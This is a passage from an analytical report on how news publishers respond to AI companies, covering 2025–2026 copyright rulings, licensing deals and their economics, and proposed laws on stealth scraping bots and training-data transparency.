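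On market effect, the newspaper has lost a visit and can cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment as evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks. The AI company will say that the visit was lost because the answer repeated facts, which anyone may do, and that a resident who wanted one list was never going to subscribe. The newspaper would need to show that readers stay away because the answer gives them the newspaper's *expression*. Expression is difficult to separate from facts in a news story, though easier in a review or a long investigation.

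Sulzberger replies that a chatbot has the facts only because its maker copied whole articles. This is a good argument against the copying, but it doesn't give a publisher ownership of the facts.

### Is the law settled?

Sulzberger said that AI companies are making choices that "violate settled law". Under settled law, copying a whole article requires permission or a legal exception, but courts have not settled whether training qualifies for the exception. The two 2025 rulings on language models mostly went against his position.

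In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so", but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each book covered. Because the case settled, no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training. The settlement is also a less useful precedent for publishers than its size suggests, because the money was for piracy and most news articles come from public websites.

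Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors. He also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, and suggested that plaintiffs could prove this by showing market dilution. In July 2026 he refused to let the authors appeal the downloading part of his decision early. So for now the appeals court won't decide whether a later fair use can excuse copying from pirate sites, according to Copyhype (2026).

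In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that Ross Intelligence's use of headnotes from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw to train a competing search tool for lawyers was not fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for the tool, many with questions taken from the headnotes. The Third Circuit was the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

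Ross lost even though its tool never showed users the headnotes, only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. That should encourage publishers, since an AI company can't assume that training is fair use just because its product doesn't display the originals.

But the facts were unusually bad for Ross. It advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI. In April, the same court had held that UpCodes, a website, was probably allowed to republish building standards that governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, explained that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site took its market.

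Both camps have responded to *Ross*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for protecting the headnotes at all, arguing that some points can be expressed in only a few ways and that copyright shouldn't restrict their use. That objection would apply to many short factual sentences in a news report. The ruling doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit.

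Many of Sulzberger's listeners work in countries without a fair use doctrine, but the law isn't settled in Europe either. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that an image model was itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

### The Times case in late 2026

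In September the two sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. The news publishers' filings included evidence that people inside the AI industry fear their technology could wipe out publishers, according to The Information's *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers*. Sulzberger had used similar material in Marseille, quoting a senior Microsoft researcher who wrote that language models promise to "substitute for the paid labor of those who created said data".

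Such statements make it awkward for the defendants to deny any effect on the news business. They matter most if they show that executives expected people to read a chatbot's answer instead of the article. A general fear that newspapers will go bankrupt is weaker evidence, because a company can legally ruin a competitor by doing something new.

By then the federal government supported OpenAI. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the group of cases that includes the Times's. The department argued that training is fair use and called the market dilution theory "deeply flawed", because copyright doesn't protect authors from works that merely compete with theirs. It warned that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and described licence fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media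 companies", according to quotations in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*. The concern about small developers is fair, but it is an odd reason to excuse companies as large as OpenAI and Microsoft.

The department also said that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*), an argument Sulzberger had rejected in his speech. But its statement asks the court to treat training separately from any outputs that infringe, which leaves the publishers' claims about copied text and retrieval largely unaffected.

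The copyright scholar Sag, in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, agreed with most of the Justice Department's statement and called it a huge victory for OpenAI, but noted that the judge is free to ignore it. He thinks licensing can work for some concentrated, valuable collections but not for the billions of works needed for a leading model. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) backed the department's argument but denied that the department had any credibility. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the statement surprised key government agencies. The statement conflicts with the position of the Copyright Office, which had taken market dilution seriously a year earlier.

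In October the news organisations asked Stein not to rule for the companies, arguing that the companies imagine a world in which they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, Hendrix reported, and by the middle of the month he had not yet ruled on fair use. He could well rule for OpenAI on training and send some claims about outputs to a jury. Whoever loses will almost certainly appeal, so a final answer in 2027 is unlikely.

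### What a publisher without $20 million can do

Many publishers have already sued AI companies. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September, and the number of publisher cases passed a dozen, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*.

On 8 October USA Today Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett, sued OpenAI in New York over the work of 19 publications, including Louisville's Courier Journal (Goodman and Sonka, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*, 2026). It wants more than $250 million (久遠, *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴 損害賠償2億5000万ドル超を請求*, 2026). The company says OpenAI trained on hundreds of thousands of its articles and that GPT-5.6 reproduces them (PayAuthors, *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI*, 2026). If it can prove that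 GPT-5.6 reproduces its articles, OpenAI will find it harder to dismiss copied text as an old bug, since the Times's examples came from a model released in 2023.

Small papers can share the cost of suing. Nearly 400 local newspapers, including the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, are jointly suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Kalau (2026) in *Arkansas's own Democrat-Gazette is among nearly 400 local newspapers now suing OpenAI*. A class action is even less of a burden, because a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the lawyers usually take their fee from whatever they win. But a judge has to approve the class, and its terms may leave a publisher out. The Anthropic settlement covered about 480,000 books, a small part of the pirated library, partly because it excluded works that nobody had registered with the Copyright Office in time.

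Registering its work is the cheapest useful step an American publisher can take. A publisher must register an American article before it can sue for ordinary infringement, and it can't claim the $750 minimum in statutory damages if it registers too late. In 2024 the Copyright Office began letting news websites register a month of updates in one application, for $95.

A publisher that never registered its articles may still have a claim under another part of the DMCA, which forbids removing information such as the author's name and the title in order to hide infringement. Raw Story, an independent news site, sued OpenAI on this basis in February 2024. AlterNet is also a plaintiff, according to *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026). Judge McMahon dismissed the case because she saw no real injury, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit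 revived it on 4 December 2026. The court accepted that removing this information while extracting an article's text, as OpenAI allegedly did, involves unauthorised copying, a harm courts have long recognised (Raw Story, 2026). Raw Story can now file an amended complaint, though it still has to prove that OpenAI removed the information on purpose. The ruling binds Stein and keeps available a type of claim that suits small publishers.

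Publishers can also support someone else's case. The News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers and Digital Content Next all filed briefs for the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation, so their members were represented at no cost beyond their dues. A judge can learn from a good brief how a ruling would affect a 10-person newsroom, but a brief can't make up for evidence that the plaintiffs failed to collect.

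A small-claims tribunal hears copyright disputes, but it can award no more than $30,000 and the defendant can refuse to take part, so it is nearly useless against an AI company.

Publishers can wait for the Times to win at no cost, but copyright owners have only three years to sue. In New York courts, that period starts when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. OpenAI can argue that every publisher should have known by December 2023, when the Times's suit made news around the world. The deadline may partly explain the autumn's rush of lawsuits. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeds, publishers could still sue over later copying, including each new retrieval of an article, but a publisher that wants money for the early training runs should see a lawyer now.

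## When is a licensing deal with an AI company worth signing?

In his second step, "Deal carefully", Sulzberger set two tests for an offer: fair value, and a meaningful say over how the AI company uses the work. A licensing deal can pay within months, while a lawsuit may take years to bring in money.

A publisher with an offer will often earn more by signing than by refusing, because it loses readers to AI answers either way. But a publisher that signs can still end up poorer than it was before AI answers existed, and it may give up legal claims worth more than the fee.

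### What a publisher sells

A training licence lets an AI company copy articles to build its models. The publisher can't fully withdraw the articles when the contract ends, because finished models still reflect them. At most, the contract can keep them out of later models. Training is also the use that American courts are most likely to allow without payment. If Judge Stein rules for OpenAI on training, the price of a training licence in the United States will probably fall, so a publisher that wants to sell one has a reason to do so soon.

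A licence for retrieval and display covers the articles an AI product fetches and the summaries or excerpts it shows. The publisher loses some visits. But news dates quickly, so the AI company has to keep paying if it wants next week's articles. That makes retrieval the better thing to sell, as long as the publisher can block a company that stops paying.

In a revenue share, the publisher gets part of what the AI product earns. ProRata, for example, builds AI search boxes for publishers' own websites, according to the Reuters Institute. The boxes answer readers' questions from licensed articles and show an ad. The publishers whose articles contributed to the answer split half of the revenue in proportion to their contributions. If an ad earns $10 and 40% of the answer came from one newspaper, that newspaper gets $2. The publisher earns little if few people use the box, and it has to trust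 ProRata's software to measure how much its articles contributed.

Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed a pay-per-use deal with Amazon in 2026, according to Press Gazette. Under a deal like this, a publisher can estimate its minimum price per use by multiplying the value of a visit to its site by the chance that an AI answer replaces one. If a visit brings in 3 cents and one answer in five replaces a visit, the publisher should receive at least 0.6 cents per use.

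On 30 November 2026, Apple announced deals that let its assistant, Siri AI, draw on news articles. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* reports that Apple pays publishers according to use, from a fixed pool of money. The deals cover more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Those Apple named include the AP, the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post, but not the Times.

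A fixed pool limits how much Apple pays. Suppose it holds $100 million and one newspaper accounts for 2% of the use. The newspaper gets $2 million whether Siri AI answers a billion news questions or ten billion. If Apple adds publishers, as it plans to, without adding money, the average payment falls. Apple has not disclosed the size of the pool, though *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content* (Katz, 2026) described talks about nine-figure sums in August.

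### What AI companies have paid

The Times's licence with Amazon was the paper's first with an AI company. It covers the Times's news, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). The companies did not disclose the price, but Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The licence lets Amazon train models on the material and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa.

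That fee was nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. One year's fee roughly covers what the paper had spent on its AI lawsuits by June 2026. If ten AI companies each paid the same amount, the fees would cover a little over a tenth of what the Times spends on journalism.

News organisations have also reported prices for a few other large deals:

| Publisher and AI company | Reported price | Per year | Source |
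|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | About $50 million | To Vima |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Up to $50 million | Press Gazette |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | $20–25 million | To Vima |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | At least $25–30 million over three years | About $8–10 million | To Vima |

Most publishers can't expect sums like these. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year.

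Sulzberger complained in June that even Anthropic was unwilling to pay for the journalism in its products. But in November, Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026).

Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025, but it described them as extensions of existing partnerships and didn't mention licensing. That wording lets Google pay publishers without conceding that it needs their permission. Other agreements may never become public. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) links to a report that Mediahuis, a large European publisher, had secretly made a €40 million deal with Google.

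This secrecy makes Sulzberger's first test hard to apply. An AI company knows the price of every deal it has signed, while a publisher usually knows only the prices of its own deals and any that have leaked.

By June 2026, news publishers had signed 146 deals with AI companies in three years and filed 23 lawsuits, according to figures from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism quoted in *A. G. Sulzberger on why publishers should fight AI companies (and how)* (Suárez, 2026). Deals are common, but these counts don't show that six publishers sign for every one that sues, because one lawsuit can have hundreds of plaintiffs and one deal can cover many titles. Nearly 400 local newspapers have jointly brought a single case. An earlier tracker, *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 deals by February 2025 and linked licensing and revenue-share deals to 704 news brands. The Tow Center's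 *AI Deals and Disputes Tracker* (2025) relies on public information, so it misses secret deals. The lawsuit count is also out of date because more cases were filed in the autumn.

### Is half of 1% too little?

Sulzberger estimates that creators receive less than half of 1% of private American AI investment, which would be less than $1.75 billion of the nearly $350 billion invested in 2025.

The known news deals are far below that limit. The four in the table total at most about $135 million a year, less than 0.04% of the investment. If all 146 deals in the Tow Center's count paid $5 million a year, the total would be $730 million, or about 0.2%.

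But Sulzberger's estimate also covers novelists, musicians, photographers and everyone else whose work AI companies use. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors alone equals about 0.43% of 2025's investment. Adding the news deals and the fees paid to other rights holders could push the total above his limit. Leaving the settlement out is reasonable because it compensated authors for piracy, but the estimate then covers only licence fees rather than everything creators receive.

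The comparison with AI investment shows that AI companies can afford to pay, but it is a poor way to set a price. Investment depends on what investors hope to earn from all of AI, including software that writes code or designs drugs. If investment halved next year, the value of a local paper's investigation into county bridges wouldn't halve with it.

Sulzberger's comparison with Nvidia is more useful. Nvidia gets a large share of AI spending because AI companies have to buy its chips, whereas they can get most articles for free. So publishers' small share partly reflects weak bargaining power, and publishers that make their articles harder to take should be able to charge more.

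A fair price also depends on how much worse the AI product would be without the publisher's work. AI companies have a good argument that they can do without any single publisher. Even the Times made up only a tiny part of the C4 training dataset, so leaving out one newspaper probably changes little. A chatbot that can't fetch one paper's account of an election can fetch another's. The argument is much weaker when only one newsroom has the story. It is also weaker for publishers as a group, since an assistant with no news articles would struggle to answer questions about today's events.

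### A worked example

A hypothetical regional news site gets 50 million visits a year and earns 3 cents in advertising from each, or $1.5 million in total. An AI company offers it $300,000 a year for a licensing deal. If the publisher refuses, AI answers take 25% of its visits, because chatbots can still use rival sites and unauthorised copies. If it signs, AI answers take 30%, because they become fuller and more up to date.

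| | Visits | Income from visits | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI answers | 50 million | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Publisher refuses | 37.5 million | $1,125,000 | $0 | $1,125,000 |
| Publisher signs | 35 million | $1,050,000 | $300,000 | $1,350,000 |

Signing brings the publisher $300,000 and costs it an extra $75,000 in lost visits, so it ends up $225,000 better off than if it had refused. But it has lost $450,000 worth of visits to AI in all, $150,000 more than the fee. The AI company can truthfully say it paid four times what the deal cost the publisher, even though the fee covers only two-thirds of the publisher's losses from AI.

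The example also shows why publishers accept low offers. Any fee above $75,000 leaves the publisher better off than refusing, and an AI company that knows this has little reason to offer $450,000. A publisher can improve its position by reducing what it would lose without a deal. If better blocking and more loyal readers cut that loss to 10%, signing would cost $300,000 more than refusing, and the publisher could reject any lower fee.

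The 30% is the most uncertain number. The loss could be smaller if the AI company agrees to prominent links, though TollBit recorded a sharp fall in click rates for sites with AI deals during 2025.

The loss of visits could also grow as readers get used to asking the chatbot. Suppose the loss under the deal rises from 30% in the first year to 40% in the second and 50% in the third, while the loss without a deal would have stayed at 25%. Over three years the publisher collects $900,000 in fees and loses an extra $675,000 in revenue from visits, leaving it $225,000 ahead. If the AI company then declines to renew and the readers don't come back, the publisher loses $375,000 a year compared with never having signed, which wipes out its gain within eight months. This is a good reason to follow Sulzberger's advice to consider the long-term viability of each deal.

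### Keeping a say over the work

Sulzberger's second test covers what the contract forbids and whether the publisher can check that the AI company complies. The publisher can license its articles for retrieval but not for training, limit the length of excerpts, and require a link beside each answer. It can also require the company to fetch an article again after a correction, so that the chatbot doesn't keep repeating the mistake.

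The Amazon licence refers to "summaries and short excerpts", which seems to rule out showing whole articles. But according to GeekWire, the Times also said its work would appear in "a variety of Amazon customer experiences". If the contract is that broad, it could cover products that Amazon had not invented when the Times signed.

It is harder to check whether an AI company does what it says. Apple says that Siri AI's answers include links to their sources. In *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, Scire (2026) describes asking Siri AI for the weekend's news on the day of the announcement. It gave no links for any of its three top stories. When she asked about Boston, it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two television stations, none of which were on Apple's initial list of partners.

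Scire tried only a few questions on a product still in beta, so her test can't show how often links are missing. But it shows a problem with paying by use. If an answer names no source, a publisher can't tell whether its article contributed. The publisher needs usage records from Apple, and preferably the right to audit them. Siri AI also runs on Google's Gemini models, so a publisher should make sure a licence for Apple doesn't let Google use the articles too.

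The Audiencers advised publishers to know whether they are getting a product partnership or "just a defensive payout". One way to tell is whether the AI product would lose something its users want if the publisher left. If so, the publisher can expect to negotiate again. A company that is mostly paying to avoid a lawsuit may stop paying once the legal risk ends.

### What happens to the right to sue

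A licence may include a release, a promise by the publisher not to sue over past copying. The release can cost the publisher more than the lost visits. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, 5,000 articles registered in time could bring $3.75 million if the court counts each one separately. With a one-in-four chance of winning, the claim would still be worth more than $900,000 before legal costs, three times the annual fee in the example. A publisher that has registered nothing gives up much less, and might reasonably offer a release for a higher fee.

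The length of the contract matters too, because the courts haven't settled the law. A publisher that expects them to side with publishers should prefer a short deal, so it can negotiate again after the ruling. One that expects them to side with AI companies should try to get a fixed fee for as many years as possible.

Deals also affect other publishers' lawsuits. Signed licences help show that a licensing market exists, but courts may also consider them when calculating a publisher's losses, so a cheap deal can reduce what others recover.

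Sulzberger objected that AI companies advertise their licensing deals while arguing in court that they owe creators nothing. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can expect to win a lawsuit and still pay to avoid one. It may also want a reliable feed of articles, which is easier to use than scraped pages.

Even failed negotiations can help a publisher in court. CNN tried to reach an agreement with Perplexity in 2025, then sued it in May 2026. CNN argues that the talks show Perplexity knew it had no permission.

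The order in which publishers sign also affects their bargaining power. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Once a rival has signed, a smaller publisher has less to offer, because the chatbot already has a source for most national news. SPUR's shared standards could help, but its members still make their own deals.

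### What publishers expect to earn

Most news executives don't expect AI licensing to transform their finances. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 20% expected significant revenue from it in three years' time, 49% a minor contribution and 20% nothing. Nobody expected it to become their main source of revenue, according to Suárez.

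The institute surveyed 280 news leaders from 51 countries and territories between 18 November and 20 December 2025. It chose them for their senior positions and says they are not a representative sample. The optimists mostly worked for upmarket news companies. Those who expected nothing came mainly from local publishers, public broadcasters and smaller countries.

Sulzberger told the delegates that the "vast majority" of publishers expect no significant income from AI platforms. If he meant this survey, the figure is 69%, a clear majority, but one in five do expect significant income. The survey predates News Corp's deal with Meta and the Apple programme, so executives might be somewhat more hopeful now.

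### Can a publisher sue and license at the same time?

The Times looks inconsistent to some people because it accuses OpenAI of theft while selling similar rights to Amazon. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, answered in September 2026 that AI companies "have to pay us". According to Katz, she set three conditions for any agreement: the Times's permission, control over how the AI company uses its work, and compensation that the Times considers fair and sustainable. The conditions on control and compensation closely match Sulzberger's two tests.

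That position is consistent, because licensing work to one company doesn't give another permission to use it. Many other publishers also license their work to some AI companies and sue others. News Corp licenses its work to OpenAI and Meta while two of its subsidiaries sue Perplexity, and USA Today Co. joined Apple's programme less than two months after it sued OpenAI.

The Amazon deal weakens one part of Sulzberger's argument. He warned that AI products built on journalism replace the journalism, but the Times lets Amazon train models on its articles and show summaries of them. The Times evidently thinks the harm is acceptable at the right price and with enough control. A smaller publisher can't tell what that price or those controls should be, because the Times and Amazon have not published their contract. Other publishers could judge fair value much better if Amazon let the Times release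 the main terms.

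## What laws does he want, and are they being passed?

Sulzberger's third step is "Push your legislators". He thinks lawmakers may listen because AI is increasingly unpopular. His four demands concern copyright, bots, transparency and defamation. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law meeting any of them. The EU had gone furthest, requiring AI companies to publish a summary of their training data.

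### Keeping copyright strong

In the United States this demand is mostly defensive. Copyright already covers news articles, so if the courts rule that training requires permission, publishers need Congress only to leave the law unchanged. If the courts rule that training is fair use, publishers will need a new statute. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in July 2025, would let copyright owners sue a company that trained on their work without their express consent.

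AI companies, by contrast, want the government to guarantee that they can keep training on copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race is effectively over if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American ones can't. Google asked for similar freedom the same month. The Trump administration has largely agreed. In March 2026 it told Congress that training doesn't break copyright law, though it wanted the courts to decide, and in September the Justice Department backed OpenAI in the Times's case.

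Chinese companies can copy American articles whatever Congress does, but licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage only if it cost enough to slow them down. The four large news deals with reported prices add up to less than 0.04% of private American AI investment. A better objection to licensing is that it would be difficult to find and pay the owners of billions of other works, but this applies far more to blogs and forum posts than to newspapers, which have rights departments and trade associations.

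The China argument is also much weaker for retrieval. Requiring AI companies to pay a newspaper before summarising that morning's story would hardly affect which country builds the most capable model. Congress could allow free training for reasons of national security and still require payment for news in AI answers. Sulzberger replied that America weakens itself by abandoning the protection its creative industries rely on. That is a fair point, but he didn't compare that loss with the possible harm from slower AI development.

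AI companies also argue that they need copyrighted work. Sulzberger quoted OpenAI's admission to a committee of Britain's House of Lords that nobody could build the best current models from uncopyrighted works alone. OpenAI explained to the committee that copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts. That is a good reason to let developers use copyrighted work, but it doesn't follow that they should get it for free, since they also need electricity to train models and have to pay for it.

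The EU already has a compromise in its 2019 Copyright Directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved that right. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Many publishers use robots.txt for this, so the file can have a legal force in Europe that Judge Stein ruled it didn't have in New York.

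Publishers dislike having to opt out. An opt-out doesn't remove copies that AI companies already hold, and it has to be in a form that software can read. A Hamburg appeals court held in December 2025 that a ban in ordinary English on a website's terms page hadn't met that requirement in 2021. Lawyers also dispute whether the exception, which legislators wrote before ChatGPT existed, should cover generative AI.

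The European Commission is doing preparatory work on a revision of the directive, which calls for a review from June 2026. It has also consulted on which technical opt-out standards AI companies should have to recognise. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament asked for more, including fair payment and full control for news publishers over the use of their work in training. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the law. If the Commission just standardises the opt-out, publishers will find it easier to refuse the use of their work but will get no new right to payment. A right to payment would help publishers more, but AI companies would fight it harder.

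Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed adding a commercial exception that rights holders could opt out of, as in the EU. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and only about 3% of the self-selected respondents to the government's online questionnaire supported it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law until it was confident in the reform.

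Publishers have kept the stricter British rule, but it doesn't stop a company from training its model in a country with looser rules and then selling it to British customers. Getty Images dropped its main claim about training from its London case because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

### Making bots identify themselves

Publishers have focused most of their American lobbying on Sulzberger's second request. On 23 July, Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 American media brands, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

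The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose. A bot would have to give an accurate name in its user-agent string, the short text that identifies a program to a server. It would also have to disclose what its operator plans to do with the page, such as index it for search, train a model on it or retrieve it for an AI answer.

Failing to do so would not by itself be illegal. The bill has two separate bans:

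- Nobody may use a stealth bot if this is reasonably likely to harm or burden a website's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human visitor if its use is connected with generative AI. This ban applies even if the bot does no harm.

The word "commercial" could matter a great deal. A bot that fetches one article a minute puts no strain on a server, but if an AI company uses those articles to write answers that replace visits, a publisher could say that the bot burdens its business. An AI company would reply that the ban covers how a bot accesses the text, not how the text is used afterwards, and the bill doesn't settle which reading is right.

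The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could ask a court for up to $53,000 per violation. The bill doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each page request, a bot that took 1,000 articles could cost its operator up to $53 million. If it counted the whole visit as one violation, the maximum would be $53,000, a negligible amount for a large AI company.

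Publishers couldn't sue under the bill. They would have to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to act. States couldn't sue a company while a federal case over the same violation was under way. A small paper wouldn't have to pay for a lawyer, but it would have no remedy under the bill if officials didn't act.

The bigger gap is that a bot can identify itself accurately and then ignore robots.txt without breaking either ban. TollBit's data showed that ChatGPT-User, for example, gives its name but often scrapes sites that have disallowed it. The bill would not directly address those scrapes. It also would not solve the problem with Google, whose crawler could accurately declare that it collects pages for both search and AI Overviews.

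The bill would therefore require bots to identify themselves, as Sulzberger asks, but would only indirectly constrain their scraping, which he also wants. It would still be useful, because an AI company that can't scrape unnoticed has more reason to negotiate. The bill would also apply to anyone who "directs" or "causes" the use of a stealth bot, which could include AI companies that buy articles from scraping firms. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, cites an estimate that such firms and their brokers make up a $1 billion industry.

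### Who supports the bot bill, and how far it has got

In the last week of September, executives from more than 300 news publishers went to Washington to lobby for the bill. They included the heads of Condé Nast and USA Today Co. and the president of Hearst Magazines, according to *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* (Guaglione, 2026). The News/Media Alliance has organised a similar trip every year for some time, so the turnout doesn't only reflect enthusiasm for this bill. But the publishers did what Sulzberger asked and arrived with a single specific demand.

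Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 18 November. 131 organisations, including news publishers, technology companies and groups from other content industries, supported it in a letter, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026).

The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, found no further action by late September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the legislation, though support from both parties in both chambers gives it a better start than most technology bills get.

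New York's legislature moved faster than Congress, passing the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June 2026. The act would protect only news sites but give them more power than the federal bill would. A publisher could get a subpoena to identify a bot's operator, then sue for damages and a court order to stop the scraping. The act was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in August, when TollBit (2026) compared it with the federal bill. Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have considered similar rules, according to *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026). The federal bill would leave state laws in place, so bot operators could still face several sets of rules, although the News/Media Alliance presents the bill as a single national standard.

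In Britain, the Conservative MP Damian Hinds is working with the News Media Association, a publishers' trade body, on a bill that would make bot operators disclose who they are and what they will do with the content they take. Tobitt reported in June that the bill was unlikely to become law without government backing. Britain's competition regulator may do more for publishers, because it is dealing with Google's crawler, the one they can't realistically block. It proposed in January 2026 that Google let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews without leaving search, and by August it had placed requirements on the company, TollBit reported.

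### Search engines, archives and researchers

The main opponents of these bills include groups that have no AI products to protect, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In its article *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) accept that aggressive crawling can slow websites or take them offline, but object to a law that unmasks every bot to stop some of them.

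Journalists are among the people who use disguised bots. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers disguised as ordinary Firefox browsers to investigate whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. ProPublica ran software that imitated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. EFF gives both examples and argues that companies would block such tools if the tools had to identify themselves. Facebook, for instance, shut down the accounts of researchers who were studying misinformation on its platform. Brown adds the example of studies of personalised pricing, where a company that recognises the researcher can show them the normal price.

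The federal bill is narrower than some of these objections suggest. The first ban probably wouldn't have covered The Markup's crawler, because a modest number of page requests doesn't burden Amazon. The second ban is more worrying. If a reporter ran the same investigation today and used an AI agent to visit the pages or a language model to sort the results, the disguised bot would arguably be used "in connection with" generative AI, and so be illegal even if it did no harm. Sulzberger wants newsrooms to use AI aggressively, so publishers have their own reasons to ask for an exemption for journalism and research.

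Archives have a different problem, since many already identify themselves. The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves old web pages, joined EFF and other groups in asking Hochul to veto the New York bill. It argued that websites could use compulsory identification to block archivists along with AI companies. Publishers have already restricted Common Crawl, a public web archive, because it supplies AI developers. Twenty of them, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out, and the News/Media Alliance asked it in April to remove their content, according to Bloomberg Government's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). If every publisher did the same to the Internet Archive, historians would lose part of the record of the news.

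Search engines could suffer too, but probably not Google. A publisher that can identify every bot will admit Google's because it needs the readers Google sends, but it may refuse one from a new search engine that sends almost none. A law that publishers support partly to weaken the technology giants could therefore make it harder to compete with Google.

EFF would rather target overaggressive crawling directly, with technical measures. That would help sites with overloaded servers, but it wouldn't address publishers' main complaint, which is that an AI company can copy an article once, without straining the server, and still use it to answer the questions of thousands of people who would have visited the site. EFF wants anyone to be able to read public pages by machine without asking, while publishers want to decide who may. A better-drafted bill could exempt journalists and archives, but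 the two sides would still disagree about whether everyone else needs permission.

### Disclosing when and how AI companies use news

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began.

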